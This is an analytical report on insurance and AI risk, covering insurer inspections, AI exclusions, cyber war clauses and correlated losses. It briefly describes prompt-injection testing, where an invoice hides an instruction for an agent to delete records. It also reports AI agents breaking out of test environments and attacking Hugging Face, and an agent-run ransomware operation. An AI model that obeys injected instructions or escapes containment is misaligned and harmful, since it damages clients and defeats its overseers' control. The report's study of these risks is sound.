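The 30 percent improvement is measured against the volunteers' own accident rate before monitoring. Suppose drivers in general have ten accidents per 100 drivers each year, and the volunteers had eight before monitoring. A 30 percent improvement would bring them down to 5.6. Monitored drivers would then have 44 percent fewer accidents than drivers in general, but monitoring would have caused only part of that difference.

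Monitoring therefore seems to work for people who agree to it, but the most dangerous drivers may refuse, and the volunteers might become less careful when it stops. Trout also cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, so monitoring may partly correct carelessness that the insurance caused.

The results for pollution insurance are worse. Trout reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that liability cover for frequent, minor pollution seemed to make companies' environmental conduct worse, and that a 2023 study of Chinese insurance by Shi and colleagues found at best a small improvement. Trout gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Companies that expect to pollute also have more reason to buy cover (adverse selection), so insured companies may pollute more than uninsured ones even if insurance doesn't make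 them less careful (moral hazard).

Trout thinks insurance works better for rare disasters than for minor spills, because an insurer facing a huge loss can't wait to learn about the risk from claims. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people cut back less on precautions when the insured loss is very unlikely. Trout suggests they may not have been paying attention to the risk even before they were insured. If so, insurance does little harm, but someone still has to get them to take precautions.

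Directors' and officers' insurers cover large companies that could easily afford an inspection, yet Baker and Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers seldom did much to limit misconduct. They relied on interviews with people in the business, which can show that insurers rarely monitor their clients but not how much misconduct monitoring would have prevented. The study is also 20 years old. Even so, it is evidence against expecting insurers to scrutinise a company just because it is big.

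### Where insurers have done better

Trout's explanation for these differences begins with the client. An insurer can justify a visit to one large plant more easily than visits to 1,000 small shops, even if the total risk is the same. But petrol stations are mostly small, and private insurance still seems to have reduced their leaks. Large companies buy directors' and officers' cover, and their insurers did little. **Having a few large clients makes inspections affordable, but it doesn't make insurers carry them out.**

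Specialist insurers and mutuals have a better record. Trout says nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, whose owners benefit directly from fewer claims. ANI is an exception because investors own it, but it covers only nuclear risks and employs people who understand them. This evidence could be misleading if researchers have mostly written about mutuals that worked.

Trout also cites research on Swiss housing insurance that found monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses, as one would expect if competition discourages prevention. Higher spending doesn't prove that there were fewer fires.

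People in the industry told Trout that high policy limits help too, and that policies with limits above about \$100 million get disproportionate attention. ANI offers \$500 million of cover for each nuclear site, according to the NRC. The fuel-tank insurers managed without such large limits, probably because they could learn so much from a few facts about a tank.

Insurers also have to be able to trace harm to the client that caused it. Petrol in groundwater can usually be traced to a nearby station. Asbestos claims were harder to trace because people fell ill decades after breathing it in, and some of the companies responsible no longer existed by the time the victims sued. An insurer that can't match claims to clients can't charge the clients responsible more, however many inspections it carries out.

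ANI's engineers and the car insurers' monitoring devices collect facts that the client doesn't choose. This may be the most useful lesson for AI, since cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and struggled to improve security. But monitoring also needs consequences, because drivers would have little reason to slow down if their insurer recorded dangerous driving and never changed the premium.

Frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable models, meet some of these conditions. The developers are few, and each is large enough to justify an inspection. Specialist AI insurers exist but are small, and the developers haven't formed a mutual. The highest specialist limits are around \$50 million, half the level at which Trout's contacts said a policy gets special attention. A developer can combine several such policies, but each insurer's stake stays small.

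Some AI accidents, like the attack on Hugging Face, are easy to trace, but a crime victim may never learn that the criminal used an AI model. An insurer can check a public product itself, but it needs the developer's permission to check training runs or internal tests.

A nuclear plant can't respond to an unwelcome inspection by going without insurance, but OpenAI can.

### What AI insurers check

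AI insurers have so far asked for quite different kinds of evidence:

| Insurer | What the client needs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | A certificate under the AIUC-1 standard | Outside evaluators, every quarter |
| Armilla | An assessment of its AI model | Armilla |
| Munich Re | A measured error rate on an agreed task | Munich Re's own experts |
| Beazley | Answers about how it governs AI | The client supplies the answers |

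AIUC-1 is the closest of these to ANI's inspections. It groups its requirements into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society area includes misuse that could hurt people outside the business, such as using an AI system to help with cyberattacks.

An evaluator testing the accounting agent might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to delete the client's records, an attack called prompt injection. The evaluator can try hundreds of versions and count how many succeed, which is much better evidence than a developer's statement that it takes prompt injection seriously. Trout suggests that insurers could require protections against prompt injection, just as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication.

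Testing every quarter also partly addresses the problem of changing models. If the developer replaces the model the day after a test, the new one may run for about three months before an evaluator examines it, compared with almost a year if the insurer tests only when it sells a yearly policy. The accounting agent could still do a lot of damage in three months, so an insurer would also want a new test whenever the developer makes a large change.

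An agent that fails certification can't get AIUC's insurance, so a start-up could lose a \$2 million contract that requires it. OpenAI would lose very little from the same failure unless its customers started asking for the certificate.

Armilla and Munich Re look more closely at performance. A developer whose model makes far too many mistakes could pass a governance review but would have trouble getting a cheap performance warranty. However, a model with a low error rate could still cause a rare disaster.

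Beazley's questions are the easiest to use with many clients. They may prompt a company to appoint someone to supervise its AI or to find out which tools its staff use. But unless someone checks the answers, the questions have the same weakness as the old cyber questionnaires.

### Training and internal tests

As publicly described, these requirements mostly concern finished products and the businesses that use them. An AI developer can also be a client, since AIUC insures ElevenLabs' voice agents, but certifying a voice agent is very different from inspecting how OpenAI trains and tests a general-purpose model.

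This leaves out testing. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which were among the worst incidents of 2026, all happened during tests. An underwriter could not learn from a customer-service agent's certificate whether those test environments were secure.

An insurer could set conditions for a developer's internal tests. For example, it could require the developer to block outside internet access during cybersecurity evaluations and let the insurer's own specialist try to break out of the test environment before the evaluation begins. American Nuclear Insurers' work on nuclear plants under construction is a useful precedent, because an inspector can find a badly designed barrier before anyone depends on it. The developer would have to give the specialist access and sometimes delay a test, and there is no public example of an insurer getting a frontier developer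 to agree to this.

No published claims data show that any AI insurer's requirements have reduced accidents. A one-year policy that ElevenLabs bought in February 2026 would not have expired yet. Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018, so it may have useful records, but low claims could simply mean that it chose reliable tools to insure.

When AIUC adds a requirement, it could produce better evidence by introducing it for a random half of its clients six months before the rest, then comparing how often the two groups' agents cause problems. Choosing at random would keep the careful companies from all ending up in the same group.

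This would not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose five developers together average five serious accidents a year, and an insurer's conditions cut that to four, a 20 percent reduction, which is about the same as for the fuel tanks. Accidents vary so much by chance that researchers would need roughly 70 years of data before the change and 70 years after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

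Counting smaller incidents would give an answer much sooner. If agents tried to leave their test environments 100 times a year and the insurer's conditions cut that to 80, researchers could detect the drop with only about three and a half years of data from each period, before and after the conditions took effect. The insurer would have to get those counts from the developers, though, and a developer can report fewer attempts by looking for them less.

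## How insurers came to exclude cyber war and AI losses

Since 2025, dozens of American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to stop paying for accidents involving AI. Insurers had earlier faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, which many older policies covered even though no one had priced the risk.

Property insurers used to think mostly about fires, floods and broken machinery, and many of their policies neither mentioned cyberattacks nor excluded them. Insurers came to call this unstated coverage "silent cyber". "All risks" policies were the most exposed, because they cover every cause of damage they don't exclude. If a computer virus stopped a factory, the owner could claim on a policy whose underwriter had asked only about physical risks such as fire.

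In July 2017 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, published a statement on cyber underwriting. It told insurers to identify and manage their risk from cyberattacks, including the hidden risk in policies that didn't mention them. An attack the month before had shown how expensive that hidden risk could be.

### NotPetya and the old war exclusion

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya entered the network of the American drug maker Merck through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). NotPetya scrambled files and demanded a ransom, but most victims had no way to recover their data. It spread to at least 64 countries, including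 Russia.

Merck claimed more than \$1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023). It had 26 property policies with total limits of \$1.75 billion, above a \$150 million deductible. Most insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

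Merck's policies expressly covered corrupted data, as well as income lost when a malicious act stopped Merck's equipment from working. They had no terms specific to cyberattacks by governments, so the insurers had to rely on an exclusion with wording from the 1950s.

The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The appeal court disagreed in May 2023, because courts read exclusions narrowly and had applied similar ones only to real military action. In one earlier case, the exclusion applied because a parachute flare used in a military operation set fire to a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War. NotPetya hit an accounting software company and its customers, so the court didn't have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

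By then Merck had settled with many of its insurers, and eight were still fighting over \$699 million (Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023)). Those eight took the case to the state's highest court, but the two sides agreed to drop it in January 2024 (Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2024)). The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with Zurich, over a claim of about \$100 million, on undisclosed terms in 2022. The Merck ruling, from a mid-level appeals court in one state, is therefore the main precedent.

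### When a cyberattack counts as a state's attack

Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber first. In 2020 it required insurers in its market to state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. Many property insurers could then leave cyberattack coverage to specialists.

This left the specialists exposed to losses from government attacks. In August 2022 Lloyd's told insurers selling standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's security or its ability to function. Insurers also had to define their terms and say how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible (Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023)). Lloyd's reasoned that a government may attack to disrupt another country, so its attacks could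 hit many policyholders at once.

The Lloyd's Market Association had already drafted four model clauses, LMA 5564 to 5567, in November 2021, 11 days before the trial judge ruled for Merck. It revised them in January 2023. They exclude war along with the following attacks:

| Clause | State-backed cyberattacks it excludes |
|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | All of them |
| LMA 5565 | Those that are part of a war or badly damage a country. It covers others only up to a separately agreed amount |
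| LMA 5566 | Those that are part of a war or badly damage a country |
| LMA 5567 | The same as LMA 5566, except that it still covers computers outside the damaged country, unless the attack is part of a war |

The clauses call the excluded attack a "cyber operation". The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) defines this as the use of a computer by a state, or by someone it directs or controls, to disrupt other systems or to copy, change or destroy their data. It counts a country as damaged if the attack does major harm to the country's security, or to its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, hospital care or utilities.

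Suppose Merck had bought a cyber policy with the 2023 wording of LMA 5567, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, and its insurer proved that Russia had directed NotPetya and that the attack had badly damaged Ukraine. The insurer could refuse to pay for Merck's computers in Ukraine but would have to pay for those in New Jersey. If the insurer also proved that the attack was part of a war, it could refuse to pay for any of them. The two sides could have disputed whether it was, because fighting had been going on in eastern Ukraine since 2014.

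**The insurer has to prove that a state was responsible.** Under the 2021 wording, such as *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the most important evidence was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. While waiting for that government's decision, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference and paid nothing. If the government took too long or couldn't decide, the insurer had to prove the state's responsibility with other evidence.

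A hospital might have to wait months for payment while its government decided, partly on diplomatic grounds, whether to accuse a foreign power. A company with infected computers in 64 countries might have to follow the decisions of 64 governments. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* describes this conflict between policyholders who need a quick answer and insurers who need time to investigate.

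The 2023 revision dropped the waiting period. The insurer and the policyholder now consider any reasonable evidence available, which may include a government's statement. Each clause also comes in a version without an attribution process, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) stayed closer to the original and lets the insurer draw a reasonable inference if the damaged country hasn't blamed anyone. None of these versions leaves the decision to an independent expert, so a serious disagreement would probably go to court or arbitration.

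Lloyd's then checked whether insurers were using the clauses. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, barred cyber policies without an acceptable clause, starting in July 2024. Insurers must report twice a year which types of clause their policies contain, so Lloyd's knows how common each type is.

### The AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording that most American insurers use. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. The filing also contained an updated war exclusion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025).

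The National Law Review describes three of the forms, all for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

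CG 40 47 would remove most of the coverage a developer buys the policy for. If a family blamed a chatbot for a suicide, the insurer would no longer need to argue about whether a chatbot is a professional service. The policy would still pay if a visitor slipped in the lobby. But the form would make little difference to the accounting agent's developer. Its clients lost money and records, and a developer would claim for those losses under its technology errors and omissions policy. The law firm Fenwick counts such policies among those that have silently covered AI failures.

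W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further by proposing to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. According to an article in the National Law Review, Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in several specialist kinds of liability insurance. This wording can therefore apply to policies that ISO's forms don't affect.

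CSIS points out that under Berkley's wording, someone only has to allege that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply. If a client sues an accounting firm over a tired employee's mistake and wrongly blames the firm's AI agent, the insurer could still try to refuse the claim. Clients who want the insurer's money would then have a reason not to mention AI in their lawsuits, which would make it even harder for insurers to learn how often AI causes losses.

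Exclusions also differ in how closely a claim must be connected to AI. Hamilton, another insurer, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. Even ISO's narrower phrase, "arising out of", might apply to a building contractor who used AI for one cost estimate and did everything else by hand (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Courts haven't tested these exclusions yet. The Merck ruling suggests that judges will read them narrowly, but also that insurers do better when an exclusion names the risk, as these name AI.

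Insurers have also begun to write exclusions that cover AI agents. They wrote the early exclusions mostly with chatbots and generated images in mind, but an agent can also cause harm by acting, for example by deleting a client's records. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from a trade association of insurance agents, reports that some insurers' own definitions of AI now include autonomous agents. These definitions also don't distinguish between a company's internal tools and the AI services it buys. Bloomberg Law quotes one that extends to "similar automated decision-making systems", which could include an accounting agent and perhaps some much older software.

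### Forms filed and forms in use

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, searched state records up to July 31, 2026. According to Rosanes, it found 4,078 generative AI exclusion filings across 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Bloomberg Law reports 2,369 as the number filed, but Rosanes's account is more detailed and fits the larger total, so 2,369 is probably the number in force.

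That figure counts records, not insurers or policies with an exclusion. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed in 2026. If 60 insurers each filed one form in 40 states, they would produce 2,400 records. An insurer with a form in force may add it to a policy but doesn't have to. AIG, for example, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion (AI Central, in *The coverage gap*).

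The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). According to CSIS, regulators oversee insurers' finances and protect consumers, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover. The high approval rate therefore doesn't mean that regulators think AI is uninsurable.

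Sources disagree about how widely insurers use AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far. The Australian trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests the filings will probably lead to adoption, which may become visible only as policies come up for renewal. Bloomberg Law may be right, but its description is hard to check because nobody in the United States collects reports on AI exclusions like the twice-yearly ones Lloyd's collects on cyber clauses.

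The filings also provide little information about OpenAI's or Anthropic's insurance. They come only from insurers that must file their policy wording with a state, and large or unusual risks often go to insurers that don't have to. A developer's policies could contain a much broader AI exclusion than any in the filings, or none at all if its broker negotiated it away.

An insurer that has an exclusion approved but doesn't use it may find it harder to deny a claim later. The trial judge in Merck's case faulted the insurers for not changing their wording even though they knew cyberattacks were becoming common. A developer could make the same argument about an AI loss and point to the unused exclusion. This gives insurers a reason to add the exclusions soon, even where they would prefer to wait.

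### A state, a criminal and a test

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital claims on its cyber policy, which contains one of the model clauses, and also sues the developer. The developer claims on a liability policy with Berkley's wording.

| Who is behind the attack | Hospital's policy with LMA 5564 | Hospital's policy with LMA 5567 | Developer's policy with Berkley's wording |
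|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service gives the agent its orders | Excluded, if the insurer can prove it | Excluded only if the attack is part of a war or badly damages the hospital's country | Excluded |
| A criminal gives the agent its orders | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Nobody. The agent escapes from the developer's own test | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

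The war clauses treat the agent like any other software, so what matters is whether a state was directing it. The best evidence may be the developer's records of which account used the model and from where. The developer might not want to hand them over, because if they helped the hospital's insurer avoid paying, the hospital would have more reason to sue the developer for the full amount.

If a criminal directs the model, the war clauses don't apply unless the criminal was working at a state's direction or under its control. The 2023 wording probably doesn't extend to a gang that a government merely tolerates. The hospital's insurer would pay and might then try to recover the money from the developer, whose insurer would cite the AI exclusion.

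If a model attacks on its own during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the war clauses don't apply, because no state used the model to disrupt anyone. The answer would be less clear if a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, ran the test and the model attacked a hospital. A state would be using the computer system, but not to disrupt the hospital, so the hospital's insurer would have a weak argument for refusing to pay.

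In this last case, the developer might have little cover even without an AI exclusion. Its technology errors and omissions policy might not pay, because the hospital may not be a customer. Its general liability insurer could argue that the harm was not an accident, because the developer deliberately deployed the agent. The National Law Review expects insurers to try this argument.

The war clauses depend on who attacked, while Berkley's exclusion depends only on whether AI was involved. It therefore treats the developer the same way in all three cases, although the developer has much more control over its own tests than over a foreign intelligence service. A policy written with safety in mind might insure failed containment on strict conditions and exclude attacks by states.

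### What an exclusion does to inspections

The better approval system would save the accounting agent's insurer an average of \$2.5 million a year. An insurer that excludes AI losses would save nothing, so it has no reason to pay for an inspection, offer a discount or ask about the system on the application form. It also stops caring whether the developer has hidden an escaped agent, because it won't pay for any resulting losses.

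But the exclusion removes the moral hazard along with the insurer's interest. The system costs \$3 million a year and now saves the developer the full \$4 million, so a well-informed developer that can afford an \$80 million accident would buy it unprompted. A start-up with only \$10 million would not, because it can't lose more than it has, and the system would therefore save it an average of just \$500,000 a year.

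For a developer as rich as Anthropic, the exclusion does the most damage when the developer misjudges the risk or feels it has to keep up with rivals. An insurer might have corrected those mistakes, but after an exclusion the developer is the only party with money at stake that is still looking for them.

Some insurers choose a sublimit, which covers AI losses up to a cap. If the accounting agent's \$50 million policy had a \$5 million sublimit for AI, the approval system would save the insurer only \$250,000 a year, which might pay for a questionnaire and a few phone calls.

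Most insurers weren't inspecting AI systems before they began to exclude AI losses. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers didn't model or price AI risks at all. When such an insurer adds an exclusion, the public loses very little oversight of AI, although the client has less cover.

Exclusion could increase oversight if it sends developers to specialist insurers who ask harder questions. A client with silent cover has little reason to buy an AI policy. Once that cover is gone, the client may accept a specialist's tests in order to be covered again. Cyber insurance grew this way, and its insurers eventually required safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, though there is little evidence that the insurers made their clients much safer.

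Lloyd's now makes that second step explicit for war. Since January 2025, an insurer in its market that covers a state's cyberattacks during a conventional war has had to do so in a clearly separate part of a policy or in a separate product. The insurer therefore has to decide to take the risk and set a price for it. American regulators have made no similar demand about AI. ISO's forms are optional, so an insurer can exclude AI, cover it, or continue to say nothing about it.

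### Replacement cover in 2026

Insurers have so far been quicker to exclude AI losses than to offer separate cover for them. When ISO took cyber risks out of general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no such separate cover for contractors who lose their AI cover, at least from insurers that file with the states.

Other small businesses have more choice. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for them in March 2026, according to AI Central. One of its examples is a chatbot whose installation guide causes water damage. In June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. QBE will cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for clients that can show they complied with the Act's governance rules. That is a real condition, but QBE is relying on rules that a regulator wrote.

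CSIS makes the gap in AI coverage look larger than it is. It cites a table, based on work by Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of insurance, and reports that 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, so 14 covered combinations could be enough, and the other 98 could be excluded without leaving a gap. The more worrying finding is that some of the risks aren't covered by any standard policy.

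In a Geneva Association survey of corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it, according to CSIS. For a small company that pays \$20,000 a year for liability insurance, a 10 percent increase would be \$2,000, which isn't enough to pay someone to test its AI system.

The largest developers could pay for much better inspections, but no exclusion is publicly known to have led one of them to buy a policy with safety conditions. OpenAI's reported \$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks came before ISO's forms took effect, and any conditions on it are private. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at insuring themselves, which would leave no outside insurer with a reason to inspect them.

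As of 2026, insurers have mostly written exclusions, along with some conditional cover for smaller companies. That could change as policies come up for renewal. CSIS expects that AI exclusions could become normal in the next round, and a developer that found AI excluded from several of its policies at once would have more reason to talk to a specialist.

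## Why the largest AI losses exceed what insurers can pay

Even an insurer willing to cover AI losses has to limit how much it promises to pay. One faulty model can harm thousands of policyholders in the same week, and an insurer that could easily pay any one of them might go bankrupt paying them all. A single disaster can also cost more than the largest policy anybody sells.

### A thousand policies and one model

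Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses a policy with a \$10 million limit, and each business has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up the limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or \$100 million. If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is about \$31 million. In 199 years out of 200, the insurer would pay no more than 19 claims.

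If the businesses all use the same AI model, their losses may be correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two businesses' losses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always happen together. In this example, with a correlation of 0.1, if one business has a loss, the chance that any other has a loss that year is about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. The expected loss is still \$100 million, but the standard deviation rises to about \$316 million. If the correlation is 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and \$10 billion in the other. With a 50 percent loading, it would need 67 years of premiums to cover that \$10 billion.

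The variance of the total claims, which is the square of the standard deviation, is *n* × *s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*], where *n* is the number of policies, *s* is the standard deviation of claims on one policy and *r* is the correlation between any two. For a policy that pays *L* with probability *p*, *s*² is *p* × (1 − *p*) × *L*², so *s* is just under \$1 million in this example. The term in square brackets is 1 if the losses are unrelated and about 101 if the correlation is 0.1. Even a weak correlation increases the variance this much because each policy is correlated with 999 others.

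Insurers normally protect themselves against bad luck by selling more policies, but that doesn't work for correlated losses:

| Policies sold | Expected claims | Standard deviation if unrelated | Standard deviation if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | \$10 million | \$10 million | \$33 million |
| 1,000 | \$100 million | \$31 million | \$316 million |
| 10,000 | \$1 billion | \$100 million | \$3.1 billion |

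The insurer's results become much steadier as it grows if losses are unrelated, but with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays above three times the expected claims however many policies it sells.

The insurer may not notice the correlation before a shared failure happens. Suppose that in one year out of 1,000 a defect in the shared model causes a loss at every business, and in all other years each business has a separate 0.9 percent chance of a loss. The correlation between any two businesses' losses is then about 0.1. In almost every year the insurer collects \$150 million and pays about \$90 million, so it looks well run. After 20 years there is still a 98 percent chance that the shared failure has never happened. An insurer with just enough capital for 99.5 percent of years, as European rules require, could pay about 18 claims, but the shared failure would produce 1,000.

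Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry could absorb one loss of \$400 million, but not an AI provider's mistake that sets off 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The total loss also depends on the size of each claim. Ten thousand mistakes like the one by Air Canada's chatbot would cost about 8 million Canadian dollars, while 10,000 claims of \$10 million each would cost \$100 billion.

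The developer's own insurer can protect itself from a flood of claims. Trout explains that policies usually have a limit per claim, which applies to everything that follows from a single error. If an error leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is \$5 million, the insurer pays at most \$5 million in total. But if the accounting agent corrupts records at 1,000 firms, each firm may have its own policy, and their insurers would owe up to 1,000 separate limits. **Correlated losses are therefore mainly a danger to the insurers of businesses that use AI.**

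Reinsurance may only move the problem from insurers to reinsurers. Ten insurers with 100 policies each might all buy reinsurance from the same company, which would then be exposed to all 1,000. CSIS argues that such a pool of policies behaves like one large policyholder, and that this is an important reason the largest AI developers can't buy more cover.

AI can cause correlated losses even among businesses that don't use it. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, says ransomware attacks used to require a paid team, which limited how many victims were worth attacking. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented what CSIS calls the first ransomware operation run by an AI agent, though a human picked the target. If many criminals use such agents, they could attack thousands of small businesses they previously ignored, and an insurer couldn't predict those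 attacks by asking its clients which AI models they use.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its intrusion-detection software. The update crashed Windows machines around the world, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60 percent of the Fortune 500, according to *A Closer Look* (2024), an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

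The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies about \$5.4 billion, most of it uninsured (Gorelick (2024)). It put the insured part at \$540 million to \$1.08 billion, excluding Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach \$1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Guy Carpenter estimated the insurance industry's losses at \$300 million to \$1 billion. CyberCube estimated \$400 million to \$1.5 billion, or 3 to 10 percent of a year's cyber premiums worldwide.

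CyberCube's model suggests that insurers should expect a loss the size of the one from the CrowdStrike outage every two to six years. A year after the outage, people in the industry described its financial effect as negligible but called the outage a "close call" (Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers relatively little, partly because it affected less than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. Most cyber policies also pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted 4 to 12 hours, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update that caused this one. Since it was an accident, nobody demanded a ransom or stole data. Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system would cost insurers \$600 million to \$2 billion. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that the worst cyber event in 250 years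 would cost insurers \$30 billion in the United States alone.

CSIS uses the CrowdStrike outage as a precedent for AI, but elsewhere argues that cyber losses don't automatically spread between companies that run the same software. The outage shows that they sometimes do, so AI differs from older software in degree.

AI faults could be worse for insurers than computer crashes because they can be harder to notice. A company notices a crash immediately, but a model might miscalculate a tax deduction for months before anyone noticed, and a 12-hour waiting period would then save the insurer almost nothing. On the other hand, businesses use the same model for different tasks and check its work differently. A fault that makes the accounting agent delete records might do no harm at a firm whose staff read every request before approving it. The correlation between losses at businesses that share a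 model is therefore probably well below 1, but nobody has enough claims data to estimate it.

An insurer can reduce the danger by spreading its policies across models. If its 1,000 clients were evenly divided among four models, the failure of one would cost at most \$2.5 billion instead of \$10 billion. To do this, the insurer has to know which model each client uses, and many insurers don't. Guy Carpenter already uses software to estimate which of an insurer's clients depend on CrowdStrike, so a similar estimate for AI models should be possible.

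Smaller events can also add up. Guy Carpenter counted five between May 2023 and August 2024, including CrowdStrike and the attack on the health payment company Change Healthcare. It calls them "Kitty Cats", meaning small catastrophes, and estimates that together they could cost more than 10 percent of a year's premiums if they fell within one reinsurance contract. S&P Global (2025) describes a similar case in which one supplier's failure led to claims at many insurers, after a 2025 attack on MUSE, software used at airports including Heathrow.

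### A \$100 billion loss and a \$2 billion policy

Even an insurer that covers only one developer, and so has no correlated policies, has little reason to care about losses far above its policy limit. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a \$100 billion disaster, which makes the expected harm \$100 million a year. If the developer has a \$2 billion policy, this risk adds only \$2 million a year to the insurer's expected claims.

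Some safeguards against the disaster would save the insurer nothing. An emergency shutdown system might limit the damage to \$10 billion, preventing an average of \$90 million of harm a year. The insurer would still pay \$2 billion if the disaster happened, so it would have no reason to offer a discount for the system.

A judgment-proof company is in the same position, only at a different level. The next table assumes that the developer has \$100 billion to pay claims, that its policy has no retention, and that a court holds it liable for all the harm:

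| Total harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | \$1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| \$20 billion | \$2 billion | \$18 billion | Nothing |
| \$100 billion | \$2 billion | \$98 billion | Nothing |
| \$1 trillion | \$2 billion | \$100 billion | \$898 billion |

The insurer's loss stops growing once harm reaches \$2 billion, and the developer's stops growing at \$102 billion. Between those two figures, the developer has a stronger financial reason than its insurer to limit the harm, and above \$102 billion neither has a financial reason to limit it further.

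Developers' wealth has grown quickly. In his 2025 paper, Trout thought a sudden \$20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI start-ups, though Anthropic might survive by raising more money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic held more than \$120 billion in cash and short-term investments. A rich developer that understood the risk would have good reason to install the shutdown system even without an insurer. A \$2 billion policy would create little moral hazard, since it covers only 2 percent of the \$100 billion loss. But if the developer is overconfident, its insurer has too little at stake to correct it.

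An insurer can also run out of money paying claims that are within its policy limits. If the insurer with 1,000 policies has \$500 million of capital, its owners lose \$500 million whether a faulty model leads to 100 claims or 1,000. They don't bear the losses from the other 900 claims, just as they don't bear harm above a policy limit.

### How much money insurers have

A larger policy would give the insurer more to lose. With a \$20 billion policy, the same disaster would add \$20 million a year to expected claims instead of \$2 million. But Trout finds that the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies combine several policies, and he estimates that one company could get at most about \$20 billion of cover this way. OpenAI's reported \$300 million of cover is 1.5 percent of that.

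The whole industry has far more money. Property and casualty insurers cover things like homes, cars, businesses and liability. Their financial cushion is their surplus, which is what they own minus what they owe. Trout cites a US surplus of about \$1.1 trillion, based on 2023 data. It had grown to \$1.27 trillion by the end of 2025, according to NAIC's *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report* (2026), and \$1.30 trillion by the middle of 2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026).

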